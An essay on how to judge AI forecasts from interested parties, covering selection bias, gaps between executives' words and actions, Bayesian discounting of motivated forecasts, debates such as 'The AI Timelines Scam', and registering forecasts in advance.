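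Selection of leaders seems the safest of the three readings, because some selection must occur whatever else is true. We can't determine from the surveys how much exaggeration also contributed. The surveys leave open whether the leaders knew something, though we now have an answer on one subject.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025. That year the median LEAP expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve another by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040.

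In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents working under its mathematicians had resolved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof took 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

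The experts were therefore too cautious, though the 20% is weaker evidence of this than it looks. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains why in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognizes the solution. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The one problem solved earlier, the Poincaré conjecture, was recognized seven years after publication. Mayland used the two-year rule to put the chance for 2027 at only 2%, and that forecast will almost certainly score well even though AI had solved two problems by the end of 2026.

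If recognition takes seven years again, the experts' 20% for 2030 will also get a good Brier score, 0.04. The rules are a weaker excuse for their 60% for 2040, because a seven-year delay would still leave plenty of time. Most of the remaining 40% must have been doubt about whether AI could do it, and AI did it about a year later.

Forecasters outside the panel were cautious too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people had answered a harder question, which asked when an AI would solve one of the problems independently and have the proof published in a journal. Their median answer was December 2035 (Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024)). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved in 2035.

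At the beginning of 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. His estimate was a little early, and a rival solved one first, but he was about nine years closer than the Metaculus median. Mayland considered whether Hassabis was exaggerating or serious, gave the remark more weight than anything else, and forecast 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. He suspected that many panellists had never seen the remark.

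In this case, a reader who ignored the interested party and trusted only the panel would have done worse than one who considered both. But one success doesn't show that company leaders' forecasts are reliable in general. Musk's date for AI smarter than any human passed without such a system appearing. Skill at predicting mathematics also doesn't show that Amodei's unemployment forecast, which runs to 2030, will prove right.

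The panel has since changed its forecasts a little. In spring 2026, experts raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Their median date for AGI was still 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The same survey asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, and METR reported a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

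### Who joins the field and who gets into print

People who think AGI is near are more likely to make a career of it, so they supply a large share of expert predictions. Company leaders are an extreme case of this selection effect. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, compares published predictions by occupation. In it, people working on AGI gave dates around two decades earlier than other AI researchers. People outside AI gave later dates still, though that sample was small.

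AI Impacts concluded that expert dates are probably too early, perhaps by decades, but admitted that expertise might explain why they are early. That doubt looks more important now. People who moved into AI because they thought it would soon work may have been wishful or may have noticed something that others missed, and either could have led them to join.

Publication adds a further bias toward earlier dates, which AI Impacts (2015) estimated at less than a decade by comparing public statements with surveys. Someone who expects AGI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. AI Impacts also describes how the bias can arise even if everyone is equally keen to write. Suppose ten people each write a book about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Only the five who expect it before 2050 will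 mention it. If each date falls in the middle of its decade, the five published dates average 2025, while all ten average 2050.

Record-keepers can make the same mistake. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil that by 2029 no machine would pass the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in conversation. A collection of AI predictions used by AI Impacts counted the bet as a forecast by Kurzweil but not by Kapor.

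Selection also affects arguments about danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. The first group knew less about safety research. Among experts familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

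Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but it could equally be that people who aren't worried don't read about the danger. The link is also weak. Familiarity with one central idea correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. About 10% of the people Field invited replied, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that supported the study.

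Field found that experts who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 out of 5 for agreement that we can always turn AI off, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. This looks very much like wishful thinking. Perhaps wanting AGI makes people believe it will be easy to control, but anyone who believes it will be easy to control also has a good reason to want it. The result fits both explanations equally well, so it doesn't show that either group is more biased than the other.

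### Speaking in two tongues

Comparing forecasters with one another doesn't show whether an outlier believes his own forecast. To judge that, a reader can compare the forecast with the forecaster's actions when he would lose something by being wrong. Someone who publishes 80% but privately believes 40% should act on the 40% when his own money is at stake, so a mismatch between his words and actions suggests that the published forecast was strategic.

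Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar applied this idea to stock analysts in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2014). Analysts publish buy and sell recommendations, which small investors tend to follow, and earnings forecasts, which matter more to large institutions. An analyst who sincerely overrates a company should be too positive in both, but one who wants small investors to buy has no reason to inflate the forecast, and may even keep it low because managers like to beat forecasts. They found that analysts commonly combined very positive recommendations with more restrained forecasts, especially where their incentives conflicted with investors' interests.

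Musk's forecasts can also be compared with what his staff said. In January 2021 he told investors he was highly confident that Tesla's cars would drive themselves more reliably than a human that year. In March, officials at California's motor vehicle department asked Tesla's staff about such claims. The officials' notes, which became public that May, record a Tesla engineer's view that a tweet by Musk "does not match engineering reality". Tesla told them that Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement, and that it couldn't say whether the cars would reach that level by the end of the year.

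The notes show that the company told two audiences different things, but not that Musk was lying, since he and the engineer may have disagreed. Tesla also had a reason to play down its software in front of the regulator, because California regulates self-driving cars more strictly than driver-assistance systems. So when two claims conflict, a reader can't assume that the more modest one is sincere.

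### Executives' own shares

Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate found a way to identify executives who really believed in their companies. *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2005) covers the chief executives of 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. Companies pay executives partly in options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. An executive with an option to buy at $10 when the shares cost $30 can take a $20 profit and invest it elsewhere. Since his salary and reputation already depend on the company, it is prudent for him to take much of the profit early. Some executives kept their options until the last year before they expired.

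Malmendier and Tate found that, on average, executives who held on would have done no worse by cashing in and buying a fund that tracked the whole market. These executives seem to have been sincerely but mistakenly optimistic, rather than holding on because they knew good news was coming. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), Malmendier and Tate found that such executives had 65% higher odds of buying another company, and that investors reacted worse to their purchases.

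Holding shares is harder to interpret in AI companies, because founders often keep their shares to keep control, and the staff of private companies can sell only when the company allows it. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares, though the company had authorised sales of more than $10 billion. That suggests many of them expected the price to rise, but it is weak evidence of when they expected AGI, because OpenAI could become more valuable with or without it.

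Buying shares can also be a form of publicity. In September 2025, Musk disclosed in a securities filing that he had bought about $1 billion of Tesla shares. The price rose about 3.6% that day, which added more than $5 billion to the value of the shares he already owned. An action tests sincerity only if the person would lose something if the forecast were false. This purchase was a poor test because Musk had gained more than he spent before any forecast came due.

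### Filings, spending, hiring and bets

Filings help because companies can be held liable for certain statements in them. American law protects listed companies from many lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, provided they attach proper warnings, but this protection does not cover a company's first sale of shares to the public. It is therefore useful to compare the prospectus for that sale with the chief executive's interviews. If he says in interviews that AI will do most office work within two years, but the company plans for slow customer growth in its prospectus, he needs to explain the difference. Lawyers also have a motive to make the prospectus cautious and list every danger they can think of, so the company's real view probably lies between the interview and the filing.

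Spending is a stronger test, because a laboratory that expects transformative AI in two years should be buying computing power now. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying far more. Amodei answered that if the company assumed the fastest growth when buying and the revenue came a year late, it would go bankrupt. This is a fair answer, because his forecast was about what AI would be able to do, and revenue also depends on how fast customers adopt it.

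His answer also shows what spending can reveal. Suppose a laboratory will gain $100 billion if it buys a data centre and the revenue arrives on time, and lose $400 billion if the revenue is late. Buying makes sense only if the chance of the revenue arriving on time is above 400 ÷ 500, or 80%. A chief executive who declines to buy may sincerely put the chance at 70%. His decision conflicts with his public statements only if he has told investors that the revenue is nearly certain.

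Employers who believe their own forecasts about jobs should hire accordingly. In December 2024 Sebastian Siemiatkowski, the chief executive of the Swedish payments company Klarna, said that AI could already do all the jobs that people do, and that Klarna had stopped hiring about a year earlier. TechCrunch soon reported that the company was still advertising dozens of jobs. Klarna replied that it was only filling essential roles, and its workforce had shrunk from about 4,500 to 3,500. Its hiring therefore partly matched his claims, although cutting staff also makes a company look more profitable before it sells shares, as Klarna did in 2025. That year Siemiatkowski began hiring people for customer service again because he had concluded that the cuts had lowered its quality. This suggests that he believed what he said about AI, since someone who only wanted to impress investors would have had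 little reason to cut so deeply that service suffered.

In principle, bets are the cleanest test of belief, because the odds a person accepts imply a minimum probability of winning. Anyone who willingly risks $3 to win $1 should think the chance of winning is at least 75%. In a bet on catastrophe, the person predicting it has to be paid first, since nobody could collect after the end of the world. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who doubts the danger, gave Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030.

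Doubling in 13 years amounts to interest of about 5.5% a year. If Yudkowsky could otherwise have borrowed at 2% above inflation, the deal was worth taking only if he put the chance of catastrophe above about 35%. If he would have had to pay 5.5% anyway, he could have taken it without expecting a catastrophe. The sum is also too small to reveal much about either man's beliefs, because both got more than $100 worth of attention from the bet. The million dollars that Marcus offered to stake against Musk is also too small to reveal much, because it is a tiny share of Musk's fortune. Musk's silence is weak evidence that he doubts his forecast, since busy billionaires ignore most challenges.

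### Debaters who persuade themselves

All these tests can catch only people who don't believe what they say, and repeating a claim can change what a person believes. In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele studied this at international debating competitions, where organisers assign each team at random to argue for or against a motion. The debaters' earlier opinions therefore can't explain which side they are on.

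The debaters were experienced and knew that their sides had been assigned at random, but they still came to believe that the facts favoured their side and became more confident in its position. The effect was smaller than in laboratory experiments, but an hour of hearing both sides did not remove it. Multiplying the reward for accurate answers by ten did not remove it either, as one would expect if the debaters sincerely believed their answers. Little and Nunnari's volunteers shifted towards their assigned side after writing a single short argument.

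A founder chooses his side and argues it for years. Suppose he starts out thinking that his product has a 50% chance of working but tells investors 80%. A reader who saw him keeping his savings out of the company would have good evidence that the 80% was strategic. After two years of pitching, he believes 75% and puts his savings in. The reader would now be right to conclude that he is sincere, even though pitching raised his estimate by 25 percentage points.

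## Combining the signs and deciding how far to discount

A reader who finds several weak signs of motive can combine them by multiplying odds. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company says that AI will "likely" do all of a software engineer's work by 2028. Before checking anything else, the reader thinks there is a 30% chance that she is materially motivated, meaning that her wishes or interests shifted the forecast enough to matter, whether or not she knows it. The reader then finds that her past errors tend to be in the direction that benefits her, that she gave no resolution criteria, and that her actions don't match her words.

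All the inputs below are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often motivated and unmotivated AI forecasters show each sign.

| Sign | Motivated forecasters who show it | Unmotivated forecasters who show it | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent lean in past errors | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.57 |
| No resolution criteria | 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Gap between words and conduct | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 0.88 |

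A 30% chance is odds of 0.43, and 0.43 × 2 × 1.3 × 1.5 = 1.67, or 63%. If she had shown none of the signs, the odds would have fallen to 0.15, or 13%. Using the last column guards against bias, since a reader who would have stayed at 30% after finding no signs was looking only for evidence against her.

### What "likely by 2028" is worth

The 63% describes the executive. To find out what her forecast is worth, the reader also needs to know how often each kind of forecaster would make it. Suppose an unmotivated forecaster says "likely by 2028" 60% of the time if it is true and 20% if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 3. A motivated one says it 90% of the time if it is true and 75% if it is false, a ratio of 1.2. The reader doesn't know which kind she is, so each probability is a mixture:

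if true: 0.63 × 0.90 + 0.37 × 0.60 = 0.79

if false: 0.63 × 0.75 + 0.37 × 0.20 = 0.55

The forecaster is about 1.4 times as likely to make this forecast if the event will happen as if it won't. A reader who gave the event a 30% chance beforehand should therefore raise that to about 38%, instead of the 56% that would be justified if the forecaster were unmotivated. Averaging the ratios for unmotivated and motivated forecasters (3 and 1.2) would give too high an answer, because motivated forecasters make most of the false statements that a reader hears.

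The table shows the result for other levels of suspicion.

| What the reader concludes about her | Chance she is motivated | Ratio of her statement | Reader moves from 30% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly unmotivated | 0% | 3.0 | 56% |
| None of the three signs | 13% | 2.4 | 50% |
| Signs not yet checked | 30% | 1.9 | 45% |
| All three signs | 63% | 1.4 | 38% |
| Certainly motivated | 100% | 1.2 | 34% |

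Even a forecaster who is certainly motivated moves the reader up a little. Suspicion takes a forecast towards worthless, not towards false.

A forecast is evidence against the event it predicts only if the forecaster is more likely to make it when it is false than when it is true. A founder whose product is failing might need to reassure investors more than one whose product works. If he would make the forecast 90% of the time when it is false and 70% of the time when it is true, a reader who started at 30% should drop to 25%. Lowering the estimate this way requires evidence about that founder in particular, such as forecasts that get bolder whenever a test goes badly.

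A forecast is stronger evidence when it goes against the forecaster's motive. If the executive is certainly motivated but declines to say "likely by 2028", the ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.25, or 0.4, and the reader's estimate should fall to 15%. If an unmotivated forecaster declines to say it, the ratio is 0.5 and the estimate should fall only to 18%.

### Signs that overlap

Multiplying the three ratios assumes that each sign adds new information, but the signs may share a cause. An executive who gives most of her forecasts in live interviews will tend to name the single most likely year, which can make her dates lean early, and will rarely stop to set out resolution criteria. If the other two signs add nothing once the reader knows about the lean, only the lean's ratio of 2 counts, and the chance that she is motivated falls from 63% to 46%. The reader's probability for the event rises only from 38%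 to 41%, so the overlap can matter much more to her reputation than to the forecast.

A more common mistake is to count the direction of the forecast twice. Her statement is some evidence of motive, because motivated forecasters make such statements more often. For a reader who gives the event a 30% chance, a motivated forecaster would make the statement about 80% of the time and an unmotivated one 32% of the time, so her statement correctly raises the chance that she is motivated from 63% to 81%. But the 38% estimate already includes this effect, because the calculation used how often each kind of forecaster makes the statement. A reader who discounts the forecast again using the 81% gets 36%. With no other signs, the same mistake lowers the estimate from 45% to 40%, and a reader can repeat it until the forecast counts for almost nothing.

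An absurd-sounding claim can be discounted because it is improbable, without a theory about the character of the person making it, though people may be tempted to add one. In *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning*, Alexander believes a friend in Berkeley who reports a coyote outside her house. If the same friend reported a polar bear, he would assume that she was mistaken, lying or hallucinating, because a polar bear there is so unlikely to begin with. He adds that her report should still leave him slightly less sure that there are no polar bears about.

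That slight shift is easy to ignore. One of his readers pointed out that someone who dismisses each contrary report for being weaker than their existing reasons can keep a false belief that the reports together would refute. Five independent forecasts, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.4, would raise a reader's probability from 30% to about 70%. Forecasts from five AI executives are rarely independent, so the true figure is lower than that but still above 30%.

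### Judging a belief by its origin

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake seizing its own tail. Daydreams are an unreliable source of chemical theories, but the ring was a good idea, and chemists could test it.

Whether a forecast's origins matter depends on what the forecaster offers in support of it. Anyone can run the code behind *AI 2027*, so its authors' hopes don't affect whether the arithmetic holds, though they may explain some of the inputs. An executive who says "likely by 2028" without giving a calculation is asking people to take her word for it, and how far they should trust her depends on how she reached that view.

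The most careful treatment of this is Ballantyne's *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015). He uses "debunking" to mean reducing confidence in what someone reports because they are biased, which is weaker than concluding that the report is false. Much of the paper is about what justifies the claim that someone is biased.

Ballantyne objects to inferring that a clever, well-informed person must be biased because she disagrees with you, on the grounds that this would let people dismiss anyone who disagreed with them, including those they recognise as better judges. The philosopher David Christensen rules out this inference by requiring a reason for discounting that does not depend on the reasoning behind one's own view. His rule is the philosophical counterpart of not counting the forecast's direction twice.

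You can also infer motivated belief when the evidence against a view is overwhelming and the person holding it has seen that evidence. Members of the Flat Earth Society know about the photographs from space, so something other than the evidence must explain their belief. Evidence about AI timelines is rarely that strong.

The most widely useful method is to look for a factor that tends to bias judgement. In Christensen's example, you think that Kirsten played much better than Aksel at a school music contest, and the man in the next seat thinks the opposite. Then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own view of the playing. Ballantyne adds that you should also look for anything that might cancel the bias, a step that suspicious readers tend to skip. The father might be a professional contest judge who has trained himself not to favour his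 own pupils. For someone forecasting AI, the bias might be offset by a published record of probabilities, or by having held the view before she had any stake in it.

Thomas Kelly's *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) uses "bias" broadly, for any systematic departure from a norm, whatever the cause. A critical review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects with the example of a basketball referee who misunderstands one rule and applies it wrongly to both teams. His incompetence produces systematic errors, but few people would call him biased. Berker's *Comments on Kelly* (2025) questions whether the word has a neutral sense at all. The dispute matters to readers of forecasts because "her forecasts are biased" can describe a pattern of errors while sounding like an accusation.

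Kelly also holds that a belief not based on evidence can count as knowledge if its source is reliable, and not by accident. The reviewer replies with the example of Truenorth, a man with an inborn compass he doesn't know about. When friends blindfold him and spin him round, he points north ten times out of ten, but the reviewer denies that he knows where north is. Even so, a friend who has watched all ten attempts should rely on him to find north. A founder whose optimism repeatedly proves accurate deserves some of the same trust, even if her stated reasons are poor.

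### The bias blind spot

Kelly notes that people's opinions about who is biased depend on their opinions about the subject. Some of this dependence is rational. If two readers both think there is a 63% chance that the executive is motivated, and then hear her say "likely by 2028", they should update differently. A reader who gives the event a 5% chance should now think it 85% likely that she is motivated, while a reader who gives it a 90% chance should think it 73% likely.

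Opinions about AI timelines can change fast, though. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a period of scepticism about short timelines in 2025, before many experts began predicting in early 2026 that a rapid, self-reinforcing burst of AI progress was imminent. The people who had forecast early dates all along had much the same shares, donors and employers in both years. A reader who judged their honesty by the prevailing mood would have distrusted them in 2025 and trusted them in 2026.

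Psychologists have found a less rational asymmetry. In 2002 Emily Pronin and her colleagues reported that people rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American, their own classmates and other travellers at an airport. Some participants who rated themselves above average insisted that the rating was accurate even after reading how a bias could have produced it. Later research suggests that part of the gap may come from how people understand the questions rather than from a failure of self-knowledge.

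The blind spot undermines one common reason for discounting other people's views. The philosopher Richard Fumerton suspects that some colleagues who disagree with him believe what they want to believe, and he thinks he has more self-knowledge than many of them. Most of those colleagues could sincerely say the same about him. Ballantyne concludes that debunking is reasonable less often than people would like, and that they should often become less confident in their own views.

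A partial remedy is for readers to fill in the sheet of interests about themselves, using the same seven headings and scores. They can also imagine the opposite forecast coming from someone with the same record. A software engineer who dreads losing his job might imagine that a professor with the same lean, vagueness and gap between words and conduct as the executive had forecast "not before 2045". If he would have given the professor a lower figure, either that figure is too low or his 63% for the executive is too high.

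### "The AI Timelines Scam"

In July 2019 Jessica Taylor, who posts on LessWrong as jessicata, published an essay called "The AI Timelines Scam". It began with an AI organisation that expected AGI within 20 years and kept many of its reasons secret, saying that publishing them would bring AGI sooner. A colleague of hers called this a very good lie because nobody could disprove it.

Taylor argued that several pressures push AI forecasts towards early dates. Optimists get more money. Henry Markram predicted in 2009 that his project would simulate a human brain by 2019, and the European Union backed the Human Brain Project with funding that Taylor put at €1.3 billion. Fear of rivals also attracts funding. When Japan launched its Fifth Generation computer project in 1982, some American researchers exaggerated the threat to win government support, according to colleagues who spoke privately to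 the *New York Times* ten years later. AI researchers also punish critics. Those at MIT shunned the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in the 1960s, and Gary Marcus's opponents told him to propose an alternative or stop complaining. Taylor thought most of the distortion was motivated reasoning rather than conscious lying, and she did not claim to be certain that AGI was more than 20 years away.

Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, objected in the comments that someone could have written an equally compelling essay "proving" a bias towards late dates, or towards either American political party. If so, the essay's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he thought it should not change anyone's mind. He suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying, which might at least show where the pressure was stronger.

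Taylor replied that she could not have written an equally compelling essay for the other side without lying. She said that courts hear one side at a time because some cases turn out stronger than others, and that pressure towards late dates would not remove the pressure towards early ones.

Other commenters supplied much of the material for the opposing essay. Researchers who had lived through the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after periods of hype, regarded late dates as the respectable view. Several of the field's best-known scientists had said publicly that AGI was far off. A laboratory could also attract most of the money by promising useful AI soon and AGI much later. Taylor had quoted Zachary Lipton's reply to Marcus as an example of the field defending itself, but Lipton wrote that he was considerably more sceptical about AGI than Marcus was. A field that thought AGI was distant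 would have been just as rude to Marcus, so that part of her evidence has a ratio close to 1.

Alexander's objection holds for the field as a whole but is too sweeping for the people with the clearest stake. Taylor cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years. Few of their interests favour late dates, so the opposing essay would have been hard to write about them. Her case therefore gives good grounds for the starting suspicion of 30%, or a higher one, when the forecaster is an executive, but it provides little evidence about any particular forecaster's errors, definitions or conduct.

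She also wrote that she would have published a very different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for early AGI convincing. A reader who shared her low opinion of those arguments already had a low probability for early AGI. That reader would count the opinion twice by also using it as proof that people who expected early AGI were biased and discounting their forecasts for that reason.

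The secret reasons are harder to handle. An organisation with good secret reasons and one with none could make the same announcement, so secrecy is no evidence either way. Assuming that good secret reasons exist can be as mistaken as assuming that they don't. One commenter recalled that the United States justified the Space Shuttle with savings that plainly didn't add up. The Soviet Union trusted the Americans to be rational, inferred that the Shuttle must have some hidden use, and built a copy. Another commenter proposed that an organisation could publish its probabilities, say how much of its reasoning it was withholding, and share the rest.

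Six years later, one of the original commenters admitted having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical and economic effects. The commenter said the boosters, "whatever their incentives", had been right in 2019 that people drastically underrated AI. But the commenter still thought "AGI" may have been the wrong word for what was coming, and the executives' ten-year period does not end until 2029, so the admission covers only the direction of their forecasts.

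Even if all the pressures Taylor described were real, the boosters were still right about the direction. With the illustrative numbers, a reader in 2019 who gave 30% to the claim that people were badly underrating AI, and who accepted Taylor's whole case, should have risen to 34%. If the claim counts as true, that reader's Brier score is 0.44. A reader who took "scam" to mean "false" and dropped to 15% would score 0.72, and one who trusted the boosters completely would score 0.19. One outcome doesn't show that the boosters deserved complete trust, but dropping below 30% wasn't justified even at the time.

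Matthews, another doubter who changed his mind, writes in *The AI people have been right a lot* that he was wrong in 2015 to think working on the dangers of AI was a bad bet. Admitting this goes against his past commitments as a journalist, but it suits his current employer, which funds work in that field. Readers can check his claim that the people worried about AI were right against their record, without deciding which of his interests is stronger.

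## Asking for forecasts registered in advance

People who judge a forecast spend much of their effort working out what its author meant, which the author could have written down at the start. Registering a forecast means publishing it before anyone knows the outcome, in a form that nobody can quietly alter. A full registration specifies seven things. The table gives invented entries for each, using the executive's claim that AI will "likely" do all of a software engineer's work by 2028.

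| Item | Entry | Difficulty it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will an AI system on public sale complete at least 90 of 100 software projects without human help? Each project took a professional between a week and a month. | Elastic words, such as "all" of an engineer's work |
| Resolution source | A named outside tester picks the projects in 2028, and three engineers judge the results without knowing who did the work. If no test takes place, the engineers decide from public evidence. | Picking the grader or the reading after the event |
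| Probability | 70% | Guessing what "likely" meant |
| Dates | Registered 5 December 2026, closes 31 December 2028 | Revised forecasts passed off as originals |
| Method | AI now finishes projects that take people 40 hours. That length doubles every six months, so it reaches 160 hours in a year. Allow another year for reliability. | Reasons with no inputs for a critic to change |
| Interests | Shares in a company that sells AI programmers, which will seek investors in spring 2027 | Working out the obvious stakes from outside |
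| Evidence that would move it | 85% if the 40 hours has doubled by June 2027, 50% if it hasn't | Arguing about how strong the news is after seeing it |

The last entry also allows a check before any news arrives. Her 70% should equal the average of the two later forecasts, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, and it does only if she gives the doubling a 57% chance. If her method makes her 90% sure of the doubling, she should already be saying about 82%.

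Her wishes could still have raised the 70% forecast, and she can't report an influence she hasn't noticed. Registration only makes it harder for her to reinterpret the question or the evidence later.

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), an American government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published later. Researchers had registered none of the earlier trials before publication, but had declared the main outcome of every later trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website.

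Researchers who measure many outcomes can often find one that looks good. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of seeming to help on any one measure, a trial with ten independent measures has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one apparent success. In 12 of the 25 registered trials, some other measure of heart health showed a significant benefit. Without registration, the researchers could have presented that measure as the main one.

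Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. They ruled out tougher comparisons in the later trials as an explanation, because both groups of trials used placebos about equally often. But ordinary care for heart patients also improved over the period, which left less room for new treatments to help, and the institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials. Financial motives also remained. Drug companies sponsored or supplied medicines for 23 of the 25 later trials, and every paper that disclosed its authors' financial links had at least one author who had consulted for industry.

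Some psychology journals offer registered reports, which they accept for publication based on a study's plan, before the results exist. In *An excess of positive results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis tested was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. The gap may partly reflect which ideas people chose to test, since many of the registered reports repeated earlier experiments.

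Registering a plan may achieve much less without a journal's promise to publish whatever the result. Psychologists who matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar unregistered ones found positive results in 69% of the preregistered studies and 68% of the others. A researcher who registers a plan and gets a dull result can still leave it unpublished. For forecasts, the equivalent would be an outsider's promise to publish everything the forecaster registered.

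The comparison with science is also limited. Researchers register a trial's plan before they collect data from patients, but a forecaster registers an opinion, which wishful thinking may already have shaped.

### How people register AI forecasts now

The AI Digest survey, whose 2025 results Epoch AI analysed, ran again for 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to register forecasts of test scores, revenue and public opinion by 25 January. The date of a forecast can matter a great deal. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her work on AI timelines, registered her forecasts for 2025 on 13 December 2024, when the best score on the FrontierMath test was about 2%. About a week later, OpenAI announced a model that scored about 24%. The organisers therefore also rank the 138 people who forecast before the announcement separately from the 275 who forecast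 after it.

Cotra (2026) published her next set of forecasts on 14 January 2026, with ranges as well as medians. For the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December, she gave a median of $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter.

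The LEAP panel registers its members' forecasts in monthly surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute kept the eighth survey open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, so members who answered late could have up to three weeks' more information than those who answered early.

Anyone can join question platforms such as Metaculus, or bet on prediction markets. On a market such as Polymarket, a contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. Manifold runs similar markets with play money. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, which copies a question from the AI Digest survey, divides the possible answers into bands, so it shows the spread of traders' expectations, which a single number would not. At one point traders gave each of the four shortest bands, from under three months to four and a half, a 17% or 18% chance.

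Graders can also state in advance what would change their verdicts. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum did this when grading eight predictions from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay forecasting AGI by 2027. The writer graded the prediction that freely downloadable AI models would fade as wrong, but said the verdict would return to "open" if those models fell more than about 18 months behind the leaders for two generations in a row. The writer set this rule two years after the essay, so it restrains only the grader.

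### Easy questions and worn-out tests

A forecaster may choose to register only questions that are hard to get wrong. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* includes whether Nvidia will keep its chief executive all year and whether a certain blogger will mention a certain AI company, with chances of 97% and 98%. Suppose someone has ten serious forecasts with an average Brier score of 0.30. Adding 20 correct forecasts on easy questions, each at 97%, would improve the average to 0.10.

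Hard questions can also fail to test what forecasters disagree about. Epoch AI notes that the research tasks in RE-Bench are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike most AI research, so a high score doesn't show that AI can do a researcher's job. Lifland and Ege Erdil, one of Mechanize's founders, disagree about AGI largely because Erdil considers benchmarks weaker evidence of how close it is, so they could register identical benchmark forecasts and still be decades apart on when it will arrive.

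The answers to some forecasting questions depend on what companies decide to publish. In the 2025 survey, many people gave low forecasts for Cybench, the cybersecurity test, partly because they thought laboratories would be reluctant to report high scores. A reader can't tell from those forecasts alone how well people expected AI to perform.

Tests can also become too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. Cotra's January list included a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest METR time horizon (measured at 50% success) reported by the end of 2026. She noted that METR would need new tasks to measure that. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

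By March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. She now guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it. She also disclosed that she had joined METR, whose measurements would settle her forecast.

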